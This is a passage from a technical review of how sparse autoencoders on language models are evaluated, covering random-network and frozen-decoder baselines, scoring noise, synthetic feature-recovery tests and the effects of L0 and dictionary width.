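The "trainers" latent also differs from the "fascism" factor, which is only sampling noise. The fascism factor would disappear with a new table of random numbers, and splitting the 50 imaginary employees into two groups would show that it was noise. The latent would pass the corresponding test, because "trainers" activates it in new text as well. It describes the random network's activations accurately, but it can't be a product of training. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE on a random network may be faithfully describing the network's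 simple computation.

A high score doesn't guarantee a correct description either. One latent in the first layer of the trained model fires on the letters "Kre" in surnames such as Kreikas and Kreber. Llama incorrectly described it as responding to words that start with "Re", often with a sense of repetition or return, but the latent still scored 0.961. This is probably because "Kre" looks more like the description than most of the incorrectly marked tokens did.

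### Two ways to get sparse structure without training

An SAE needs activations that it can rebuild from a few directions at a time. Heap and colleagues propose that a random network could produce them either by preserving such structure that the text may already have or by adding structure of its own. They tested both ideas in toy models.

The first is easiest to see with a single matrix multiplication. Suppose that an input **x** is a sum of a few features, where **z** is a long list of numbers that are mostly close to zero, *D* holds the direction of each feature and **ε** is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives

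$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}, \qquad W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

The output is still a sum of the same features with the same values in **z**, and only their directions have changed, from *D* to *WD*. An SAE trained on the output can therefore recover features that were already in the input, even if *W* is random.

Language input is very sparse, since each position holds exactly one of about 50,000 tokens. A transformer also carries the embedding forward in the residual stream, so it remains available to later layers even if they have learned nothing.

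Real layers are nonlinear, so Heap and colleagues also generated 10,000 samples with three sparse features compressed into two dimensions. In a plot, each feature formed an arm pointing away from the centre. After the samples passed through a small, random two-layer ReLU network, the arms remained and there were fewer points between them, which suggested that the network might be making the data sparser.

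For a larger test, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. SAEs trained directly on these data found the true directions almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was in a suitable range and the dictionary was large enough. Random networks scramble the directions, so they could not check for those directions in the networks' outputs. Instead, they measured how much variance an SAE could explain at a given level of sparsity. They compared the structured data with normally distributed noise of the same mean and standard deviation, before and after passing each through a random two-layer network.

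Before passing through the random network, the structured data could be reconstructed much more sparsely than the noise, as expected. Afterwards, the two differed only slightly. The network's outputs were fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely whether or not the inputs had any features. Good sparse reconstruction of a layer's activations is therefore poor evidence that the data contained sparse features.

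Heap and colleagues got a less clear-cut result with real word vectors. They used Pythia's embeddings and GloVe, a standard set of vectors based on how often words occur together. The GloVe vectors were easier to reconstruct sparsely than matching noise, but by a smaller margin than the artificial data. Sparse reconstruction again became easier after the vectors passed through a random network. This part of the experiment used only one random seed.

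The toy networks have no attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to move information between tokens, so they cannot show which process matters more in Pythia. Heap and colleagues leave that question open. They expected the control's noise to become easier to reconstruct as it passed through more layers, but its reconstruction error tended to rise with depth. This does not refute the idea that random layers add sparsity, because the control's layers were trained.

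If the structure comes mainly from the text, random networks should do worse where the interesting features are not visible in individual tokens. Consistent with this prediction, Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess because its concepts tend to be rare and to match particular words. For example, the word "serendipitous" is rare, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces at once) need not be.

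Another difference is that a record of chess moves does not show where all the pieces are, so a network has to infer the position from the moves. A latent that only identifies the latest token can't represent most facts about the board. The chess experiment could check latents against those facts, whereas auto-interpretability rewards any pattern that a language model can describe. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that random networks do well mainly on tests that a latent can pass by identifying tokens.

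### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues therefore looked for a measure of how closely a latent depends on particular tokens. They took the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and added up its activation on each distinct token. If *p*ₜ is the share of the total that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

$$H \propto -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

It is 0 if the latent responds to a single token, and it grows as the activation spreads over more of them.

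Entropy rose with depth in the trained network. It was generally lower in the randomised networks and did not rise in the same way. This fits the idea that trained layers combine words into more general features, while random layers keep passing on the token's identity. The control had high entropy throughout because its latents responded to unrelated tokens.

Some of the published records from the 6.9B model give a sense of the scale, although they cover very few latents.

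| Latents | Average entropy | Average fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, layers 0 to 12 (eight latents) | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Trained, layers 16 to 28 (eight latents) | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Control, layers 0 to 8 (five latents) | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Latents in the trained network's late layers have almost as much entropy as latents in the control, so high entropy alone could mean either an abstract feature or no consistent feature. The fuzzing score distinguishes the two. When Heap and colleagues plotted both measures for every scored latent in the 6.9B model, the control's latents had high entropy and low scores. In the randomised networks, scores generally fell as entropy rose. Only the trained network had latents that fired on many different tokens and were still easy to describe.

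Entropy misses some learned features as well. The layer 8 latent for "Development" fires almost entirely on one word, but its strongest examples all come from the names of economic development bodies. If it does not fire on "child development" or "software development", it depends on context, and its low entropy does not reflect this. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and do not present entropy as a direct measure of abstractness.

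### Does the scoring favour single tokens?

The falling scores in the table suggest an objection to the main comparison. If fuzzing favours latents that respond to a single token, the trained network scores lower because it has learned more complicated features. Its average could then match a random network's even though the two networks' latents are very different.

The Procter & Gamble latent looks specific and meaningful, but it scored only 0.713 because Llama described it poorly. All five of its published passages mention the company, and a person would probably see the connection at once. Llama instead described the latent as responding to short fragments of words, often function words or prefixes. Single-token latents seldom have this problem, because the token itself appears in every passage.

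A better language model might describe such latents correctly. Heap and colleagues used only Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, to write the descriptions. A stronger model would probably improve the descriptions of the trained network's latents more than those of the random networks' latents, since a latent that fires only on "papers" is already easy to describe. The overlap they found may therefore depend partly on their choice of model.

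This objection limits what we can conclude about SAEs from the experiment, but it supports the warning about average scores. Heap and colleagues (ICLR 2026) conclude that high average scores alone do not guarantee that an SAE has found learned features. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

A fairer comparison would match latents by entropy before comparing their scores. Latents that fire on one token would then be compared only with each other, and the comparison would show that the trained network has describable latents that fire on many tokens, while the random networks do not. The researcher would still have to report how many latents fall into each group, because an SAE could have a few describable many-token latents among thousands that only identify a token.

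## Do trained dictionaries beat random ones?

An SAE can still learn when it is trained on a random network that has learned nothing. The opposite control keeps the trained network and prevents part of the SAE from learning. Korznikov and colleagues ran this control on two language models and concluded that the usual scores hardly distinguish trained SAEs from partly random ones. Their conclusion holds for some scores and baselines but not for others.

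### Three restricted SAEs

Each of the three baselines restricts either the encoder or the decoder and lets the other learn freely. With a frozen decoder, the directions keep their random starting values. With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random weighted sum of the activation's entries, and the decoder learns which direction to add when the latent fires. A soft-frozen decoder also starts from random directions, but training can rotate each one by up to about 37 degrees, which keeps its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

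Korznikov and colleagues drew the random values in two ways. The first makes every direction equally likely. The second uses a normal distribution with the same covariances as real activations, so the directions tend to lie where activations vary most. The main results for the frozen decoder use the second method, which worked better overall for it, so that baseline already contains some information about the network. The main results for the other two baselines use the first method.

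The SAEs take activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, a larger open model from Meta. Training each SAE on 500 million tokens of web text from OpenWebText took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Most experiments used two designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold and stays at zero below it.

### Scores at layer 12

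The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. All columns except the last are averages over three seeds.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing | Auto-interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 | 0.90 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 | 0.88 |
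| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 | – |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 | – |

The four differ clearly in reconstruction. The trained SAE leaves about 15 per cent of the variance unexplained, while the frozen decoder leaves 43 per cent.

To measure auto-interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues picked 200 latents at random from each SAE, leaving out those that almost never fired. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described each latent from up to 15 passages. Each description was tested on 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. They chart the scores for the frozen decoder and frozen encoder, and report that about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

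Some of the baselines' best latents seemed to represent fairly abstract concepts, such as future events and deadlines, measurements, or people's kindness. These examples come from the top of the sample, so they don't show what a restricted SAE's typical latent looks like.

Better reconstruction does not always mean better probing. The soft-frozen decoder explains far more variance than the frozen decoder, yet it does worse at probing with one latent and with five. The trained SAE's lead over its best rival grows from 0.029 with one latent to 0.052 with five. With five latents, the frozen decoder makes about a third more errors than the trained SAE (20.3 per cent against 15.1 per cent).

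### What "match" means

Korznikov and colleagues write in their abstract that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen decoder. The frozen decoder scores only 0.554 on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder only 0.659 on probing, so neither baseline matches the trained SAE on both tasks.

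Choosing the best baseline for each score is a reasonable way to test that score. If any SAE with a random part can reach 0.73 on causal editing, a score of 0.73 can't prove that the whole SAE has learned something. But the three pairs together don't show that any single baseline SAE is almost as good as a trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the trained SAEs' averages were significantly higher. They made 30 comparisons per score, across three layers, two designs and five baselines. There were five baselines because they ran both the frozen decoder and the frozen encoder with each kind of random values. The trained SAE had the following numbers of significant advantages over each baseline.

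| Baseline | Comparisons | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-frozen decoder | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Frozen decoder | 12 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Frozen encoder | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 21 | 20 |

The trained SAEs usually outperform SAEs with fully frozen parts. Most of the evidence that the baselines match the trained SAEs comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which never did significantly worse on causal editing.

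One of the frozen-decoder baselines on Llama-3-8B failed to train. It explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, the same as random guessing. Excluding it, the totals are 29 of 29, 20 of 29 and 19 of 29.

With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the trained SAE and the frozen decoder perform equally well. For one-latent probing at layer 12, the trained SAE scored 0.721 with a standard deviation of 0.026, and the frozen decoder scored 0.692 with a standard deviation of 0.014. The gap would have had to be about 0.04 to be significant. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the trained SAE's advantage runs from about −0.02 to 0.08, so the data are compatible with either no advantage or a large one.

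Part of the uncertainty comes from noise in the scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, evaluated one fixed SAE from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random choices in the evaluation. From the spread, Chanin calculated that a difference between two single evaluations is reliable only above 0.035 for one-latent probing, 0.016 for auto-interpretability and 0.004 for causal editing. By this standard, the gap of 0.02 or 0.03 in auto-interpretability is probably a small but real advantage for training, although Korznikov and colleagues used their own sample of latents and passages.

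The causal editing evaluation adds very little noise, but the scores of Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.049 across seeds, so more training runs would help more than repeated evaluations. For probing, Chanin recommends a newer version of the evaluation, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and can reliably detect a difference of 0.004.

### An edit that changes nothing

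The causal-editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing never changes the intended fact and always leaves the others alone, so it scores about 0.5. The failed SAE on Llama-3-8B scored 0.485, which fits this calculation.

Several of the apparent matches between trained SAEs and baselines are uninformative because the trained SAEs themselves perform poorly. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAEs score about 0.51 and the baselines between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs reach only 0.53. Hardly any of these SAEs can change the intended fact without disturbing others.

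Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B allows a better comparison. The trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.22 above an edit that does nothing, the soft-frozen decoder 0.23, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder only 0.05. At an L0 of 320, the soft-frozen decoder's score rises to 0.78, higher than the trained SAE's.

### Which half each score measures

Auto-interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent fires and how strongly, not on its decoder direction. An SAE with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so it is not a random baseline in the usual sense on these two scores. Its latents may have learned to fire on meaningful patterns even though the directions they add are arbitrary.

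The frozen encoder, the more relevant control here, has the lowest one-latent probing score in the table. Most of its latents score no higher than 0.7 on auto-interpretability, while the trained SAE's latents average 0.90, so training the encoder makes latents easier to describe.

A random encoder still does better than guessing, for two reasons. First, its input comes from a trained network, so even a random weighted sum of the input's entries can pick up something the network has learned. Shi and colleagues cite a similar 2021 result from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons. Second, probing selects the latent that best separates the examples. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with the concept by chance.

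*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) tests an SAE's encoder and decoder separately by replacing one of them with a random version after training. It counts the latents whose estimated effect on the model's output exceeds a threshold. The original SAE had 328. A random decoder reduced the count to 225, while a random encoder raised it to 3,040 because almost every latent then fired. A larger count therefore does not necessarily mean that an SAE has found more of the network's features.

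### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline on causal editing, so it matters how much its directions can learn. Let **r** be a latent's random starting direction. At the limit of the constraint, its final direction is

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u},$$

where **u** is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to **r**. Training can choose **u** freely. If the network has a feature whose direction is perpendicular to **r**, the latent can turn towards it until their cosine similarity is 0.6.

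Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√2304, or ±0.02. Under the constraint, a latent's cosine with a chosen feature can therefore be about 29 times as large as chance would typically produce.

Several latents can do better together. Suppose that *m* latents fire equally strongly, with the same learned direction **u** and with random parts that are perpendicular to one another. The random parts partly average out, and the cosine between their sum and **u** is

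$$\frac{0.6m}{\sqrt{0.64m + 0.36m^2}}.$$

This is 0.73 for two latents and 0.92 for ten. At an L0 of 160, an SAE has plenty of active latents to combine in this way. The calculation gives only what the constraint permits, so finding out what training does would require measuring the learned part of each direction.

Korznikov and colleagues make a different geometric argument. For a feature in an arbitrary direction **y**, they calculate the chance that at least one of the 73,728 latents could turn to point exactly along it. That requires a starting direction whose cosine with **y** is already at least 0.8, and the probability is at most

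$$73{,}728 \times e^{-2304 \times 0.8^2/2} \approx 5 \times 10^{-316}.$$

The paper concludes that the soft-frozen SAE's performance must come from nearly fixed random directions, combined through "vanishingly small adjustments". But the bound lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is not vanishingly small. The bound rules out an exact match with an arbitrary feature but allows a cosine of 0.6. A direction scores well on causal editing if it changes the intended answer without disturbing the others, so a partly aligned direction may be enough.

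They also tightened the constraint to 0.9 and 0.95. The table lists these results between those for a fully frozen decoder with directions drawn uniformly and those for the trained SAE.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
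| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues stress that probing and editing change little as the cosine limit rises from 0.8 to 0.95, while explained variance falls. But compared with fully freezing the decoder, letting each direction move as far as a cosine of 0.95 closes about 60 per cent of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and trained SAEs, and about three-quarters of the gap in causal editing. Even at 0.95, the learned part of a direction can be 15 times as large as a typical chance cosine. Most plausibly, a small amount of learning in the decoder accounts for most of the soft-frozen SAE's success at editing.

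Probing scores follow a different pattern, staying between 0.64 and 0.67 for every restricted decoder and rising to 0.72 only when training is unrestricted. The case against using one-latent probing to test decoder directions is therefore stronger than the case against using causal editing.

### The lazy-training hypothesis

Korznikov and colleagues designed the soft-frozen decoder to test whether ordinary SAEs also stay close to their random starting points. They call this idea the lazy-training hypothesis, after a term for networks that fit their data while their weights barely move.

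The idea came from watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 5 per cent of training, its explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions had moved little. After 10 per cent, explained variance was 0.82, and the cosine similarities between the decoder directions and their starting directions were concentrated near 0.8.

These observations support a weaker claim than the hypothesis makes. A tenth of the way through training, a typical direction had already turned by about 37 degrees, the most the soft-frozen constraint allows, and it could turn further in the rest of training. Explained variance was significantly lower with the constraint in all six comparisons, whereas the constraint would make no difference if the directions of a fully trained SAE ended up within the limit anyway. At least some directions must therefore benefit from moving further.

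Korznikov and colleagues are more cautious about the fully frozen decoder. They suggest that the encoder learns to select a few useful directions from a very large random set, but say they have not confirmed this.

### Random dictionaries in other studies

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, had already used frozen decoders in a more demanding test of editing. They gave GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a book to someone. The model should continue with "Mary". They changed a few latents to try to reproduce the activation from a sentence with different names, or with the same names in a different order, and then checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly.

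SAEs trained on the task's sentences did much better than SAEs with frozen decoders trained on the same sentences. Limiting how many latents an experimenter may change therefore makes editing a better test of learned directions. But SAEs trained on general web text did no better than the frozen ones, and often needed changes to 32 or more latents for a clear effect. This comparison favoured the frozen SAEs in one respect, because their encoders were trained on the task's sentences.

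*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) found the same contrast between reconstruction and other scores in satellite data. It used two models that represent each 10-metre square of land as a vector. The SAEs had 1,024 latents, with about 16 active per square. For the AlphaEarth model, trained SAEs left 2.7 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 22 per cent for SAEs with a frozen decoder. For the Tessera model, the figures were 8.4 and 47 per cent.

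Benson and colleagues also counted how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, each latent could identify. They hoped for latents that respond to only one. In the trained SAE, 88 per cent of the latents matched at most one group, about the same as the 89 per cent with the frozen decoder. Most of these latents matched no group.

Sparsity explains this result. To count as a match, a latent had to separate a class of land from other land with an AUROC of at least 0.65. A latent that fires on a share *p* of the class and nowhere else has an AUROC of 0.5 + *p*/2, so it must fire on at least 30 per cent of the class to match. The average latent fires on only 1.6 per cent of all squares, so few latents match even one group and very few match several. Any equally sparse code would look specific by this measure. Two other measures slightly favoured the trained SAEs. In one of them,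 which used a lower threshold, 140 classes of land had at least one matching latent in the trained SAE, compared with 129 in the frozen one, though each figure comes from a single run.

A random dictionary can also show that a result does not depend on the SAE. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses an SAE to detect how fine-tuning on example answers changes a model. The change was 15.9 standard deviations away from what differences between training runs would produce. With one set of 32,768 random directions in place of the trained SAE, at the same sparsity, the figure was 16.4. The paper therefore treats the detection as a finding about the activations, not as evidence about whether the SAE's latents are real features.

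Studies increasingly use random dictionaries as controls. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) includes five SAEs with random decoders alongside five trained ones. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compares an SAE against 65,536 random directions in a study of clinical trials. A regression method that discards most of its inputs kept 107 of the SAE's latents to predict the size of a trial, but 408 of the random directions. This suggests the SAE concentrates the relevant information in fewer units, although the number kept also depends on how strictly the method discards inputs.

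Other work uses controls to decide which scores to trust. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs on image data with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The untrained SAE is a weaker baseline than a frozen one, because neither its encoder nor its decoder has learned anything. Scores based on matching latents to labelled concepts were much lower for both controls, but another measure, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Chanin found a similar fault in two SAEBench scores that involve removing latents. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as the SAE trained.

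### The proposed protocol

Korznikov and colleagues recommend four steps for anyone who cites standard scores as evidence that a new SAE design has learned meaningful features.

1. Train all three baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE. Draw the frozen decoder's directions using the covariances of real activations, and draw the random values for the other two evenly.
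2. Evaluate the new SAE and the baselines on every score used to support the claim.
3. Repeat with several seeds where possible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Interpret the gap on each score separately, without combining them into a single pass or fail.

One set of baselines for an SAE of this size takes about 36 hours on one processor, at 12 hours per run. Separating the scores is especially useful because an SAE and its baselines can differ clearly in explained variance without differing in editing. Researchers who follow the protocol should also report the editing score of an intervention that does nothing and check which half of the SAE each score depends on.

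Korznikov and colleagues have softened their conclusion. In February 2026, they described SAEs in their summary as "barely better than random baselines". They end the abstract of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, by saying that current metrics are not enough to certify that features are meaningful. In the abstract of the November version, they still say that SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms, but in the discussion they present the findings as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

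## How many true features do sparse autoencoders recover when the truth is known?

Nobody knows which features Gemma-2-2B has, so nobody can count how many of them a trained SAE has recovered. Researchers can instead test SAEs on simulated data, as psychometricians did with retention rules. They choose a set of feature directions, generate artificial activations from them, train an SAE on those activations and check which directions it recovers.

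### Planting 3,200 directions

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions **f**ᵢ in a space of only 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation is a weighted sum of the few features that happen to be active:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, \mathbf{f}_i$$

Here *b*ᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and *c*ᵢ is its strength, which varies around 1. On average 20 features are active at once. Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that contain the smaller ones. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both of which matched the true values.

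In the first version of the test, all features were equally frequent. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In the second version, feature frequencies had a long tail, as they seem to in language models. The most common features were active in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

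Those low percentages count every feature equally, however rare. With this distribution of frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features produce about 55 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent produce almost 99 per cent. An SAE that finds 8 per cent of the features has therefore missed less than it seems. But explained variance is a poor measure of recovery, because it was the same for dictionaries that cover roughly half of the activity as for those that cover nearly all of it.

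Missed rare features can't explain the failures when all features were equally frequent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeds because it limits the number of active latents for each activation, while the other designs leave more room for alternative solutions.

The crowding of the directions probably matters too. If an encoder had all the correct directions and measured each activation against them, a present feature would give a reading of about 1. An absent feature would give 0 on average, but with a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, because its direction overlaps with those of the 20 present features. Absent features outnumber present ones by 159 to 1, so by a rough calculation about 13 of the 20 largest readings would come from absent features. The theory that Shi and colleagues review also implies that this is a hard case. For a single linear map to read back every combination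 of active features, the number of dimensions has to grow almost with the square of the number active. With 20 active features, that square is 400, but this test has 100 dimensions.

### How similar is similar by chance?

A simple SAE did much better in an earlier toy experiment by the AI company Conjecture, recovering almost all the planted features even when its dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. In that experiment, described in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Conjecture planted twice as many features as dimensions, while Korznikov and colleagues planted 32 times as many. The sparsity penalty had to be about right, but the acceptable range spanned almost a factor of ten.

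Conjecture scored recovery by the mean max cosine similarity. For each of the *N* true features, the researcher finds the decoder direction **d**ⱼ closest to it, and then averages these best cosines:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(\mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

Perfect recovery scores 1, but a dictionary that has learned nothing still scores above 0, because the best of many random directions is always somewhat close to the target. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that one random direction has a cosine of at most *x* with the target, the probability that the highest of *M* such cosines is at most *x* is *F*(*x*)ᴹ. In 100 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the highest of 3,200 cosines is usually about 0.35, or three and a half standard deviations above zero.

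| Setting | Dimensions | Directions in the dictionary | Typical best cosine by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues' planted features | 100 | 3,200 | 0.35 |
| A small language model | 128 | 8,192 | 0.33 |
| An SAE on a larger synthetic test | 768 | 4,096 | 0.13 |
| An SAE on Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 73,728 | 0.09 |

The second row comes from *Research update: sparse autoencoder features are bimodal*, a post that compared a dictionary of 1,024 latents with one of 8,192, both trained on the same small model. The best cosines clustered near 1 and near 0.3, and the lower cluster had almost exactly the shape that two random dictionaries produce. An average would have hidden this, so it is better to plot the whole distribution next to the one from random dictionaries.

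Even in 100 dimensions, there is a negligible chance that any of the ten million pairs of a planted feature and a random direction has a cosine above 0.8. BatchTopK's three matches at this cut-off were therefore real, though very few. The cut-off can still hide partial success, since a latent with a cosine of 0.7 counts as a failure just as one at 0.35 does.

The mean max cosine has two other weaknesses. Several true features can share one latent as their best match, and latents that match no true feature don't lower the score. One-to-one matching avoids the first problem because it pairs each latent with at most one feature.

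### Features with families

Real features are seldom independent. "Golden retriever" implies "dog", and a dog isn't a bird. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds such relations into a standard test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at once, and the most common feature fires 40 per cent of the time. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can fire only when its parent does and siblings never fire together.

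The remaining correlations come from how the generator decides which features fire. For each activation, it draws a score for every feature, and the feature fires if its score passes a threshold. The scores are correlated because they follow the common factor model, a standard model in psychometrics, with 25 factors. With the standard settings, the factors account for about a quarter of the variance of a typical score.

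The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs trained on language models presumably also have fewer latents than there are features to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with five seeds each, at L0 values from 15 to 45. They matched latents to features one-to-one and measured the average cosine similarity of the pairs, which is about 0.15 by chance. They also treated each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature and computed its F1 score, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

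Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with an F1 score of about 0.88, although they reconstructed activations poorly. Raising the L0 increased recall and lowered precision for every design. All of them scored well below supervised classifiers, which averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The classifiers had the advantage of labels showing when each feature was active, but their success shows that a linear readout of the activations can detect features that the SAEs failed to isolate.

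The matching pursuit SAE, by contrast, gave the best reconstruction of all five designs, but its latents matched the true features poorly. It chooses latents one at a time by finding the direction that best fits the activation, subtracting that direction's contribution, and repeating the search on what is left. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the features overlap more. As the overlap increased, the other designs explained less variance, while matching pursuit explained more even though its latents matched the true features less well. Its extra reconstruction therefore came from exploiting accidental overlaps, which is strong evidence against ranking designs by explained variance.

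Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same synthetic data and got a different ranking.

| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | MMCS, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | MMCS, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

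All of these scores are well above chance, which is roughly 0.13 to 0.15 here. But Matryoshka, which ranked first in the benchmark's own paper, comes last. The two teams used different matching scores and training settings, so neither ranking can be attributed to the designs alone. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso modified the Matryoshka training loss to revive latents that had stopped firing, which helped most at low L0.

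### When too few latents may fire

In the first experiment, the researchers knew the right L0 and could set the SAEs to match it, but on a language model they would have to guess. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested the effect of a wrong guess, starting with five orthogonal features. On average, two were active at a time, and feature 0 tended to occur together with each of the other four.

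With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, it learned incorrect latents even though training started from the correct solution. The latents for features 1 to 4 each mixed in some of feature 0. When feature 0 instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents included a negative component of it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could similarly include a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature, since the two subjects rarely appear together.

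When the L0 is too low, an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing features together. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the correct directions and let only five latents fire. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while an SAE trained at the same L0 reached 2.73 with the wrong directions. They also proved that when the L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so training will move away from it. Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse than the incorrect one.

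Setting the L0 too high also produced mixed latents, but many others stayed correct, whereas a low L0 damaged every latent. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and decreased to 11 during training learned the right features, but one whose L0 started at 2 and increased did not fully recover.

For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions, so mixing should raise this average. In the toy model, the average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when the L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing also worked best near that value. Many published SAEs have an L0 under 100. In one layer of Gemma, the average was nearly flat over a wide range above that point, so the method is better at detecting an L0 that is too low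 than at finding the right one.

### Narrow dictionaries and wide ones

A dictionary with too few latents causes similar damage, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. Its simplest example has one latent and two features at right angles to each other. Feature 1 occurs alone 30 per cent of the time, both features occur together 10 per cent of the time, and feature 2 never occurs alone.

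If the latent points exactly along feature 1, the average squared error is 0.1, all of it from the missing feature 2. The best direction can be worked out from the matrix of average products between the features' values:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The leading eigenvector has a cosine of 0.96 with feature 1 and 0.29 with feature 2, and the error drops to 0.07. The single latent is a principal component (computed without subtracting the means), and it blends correlated features, as Hotelling's first component blended reading with arithmetic. With a cosine cut-off of 0.8, this latent would count as a recovery of feature 1, even though it also includes part of feature 2.

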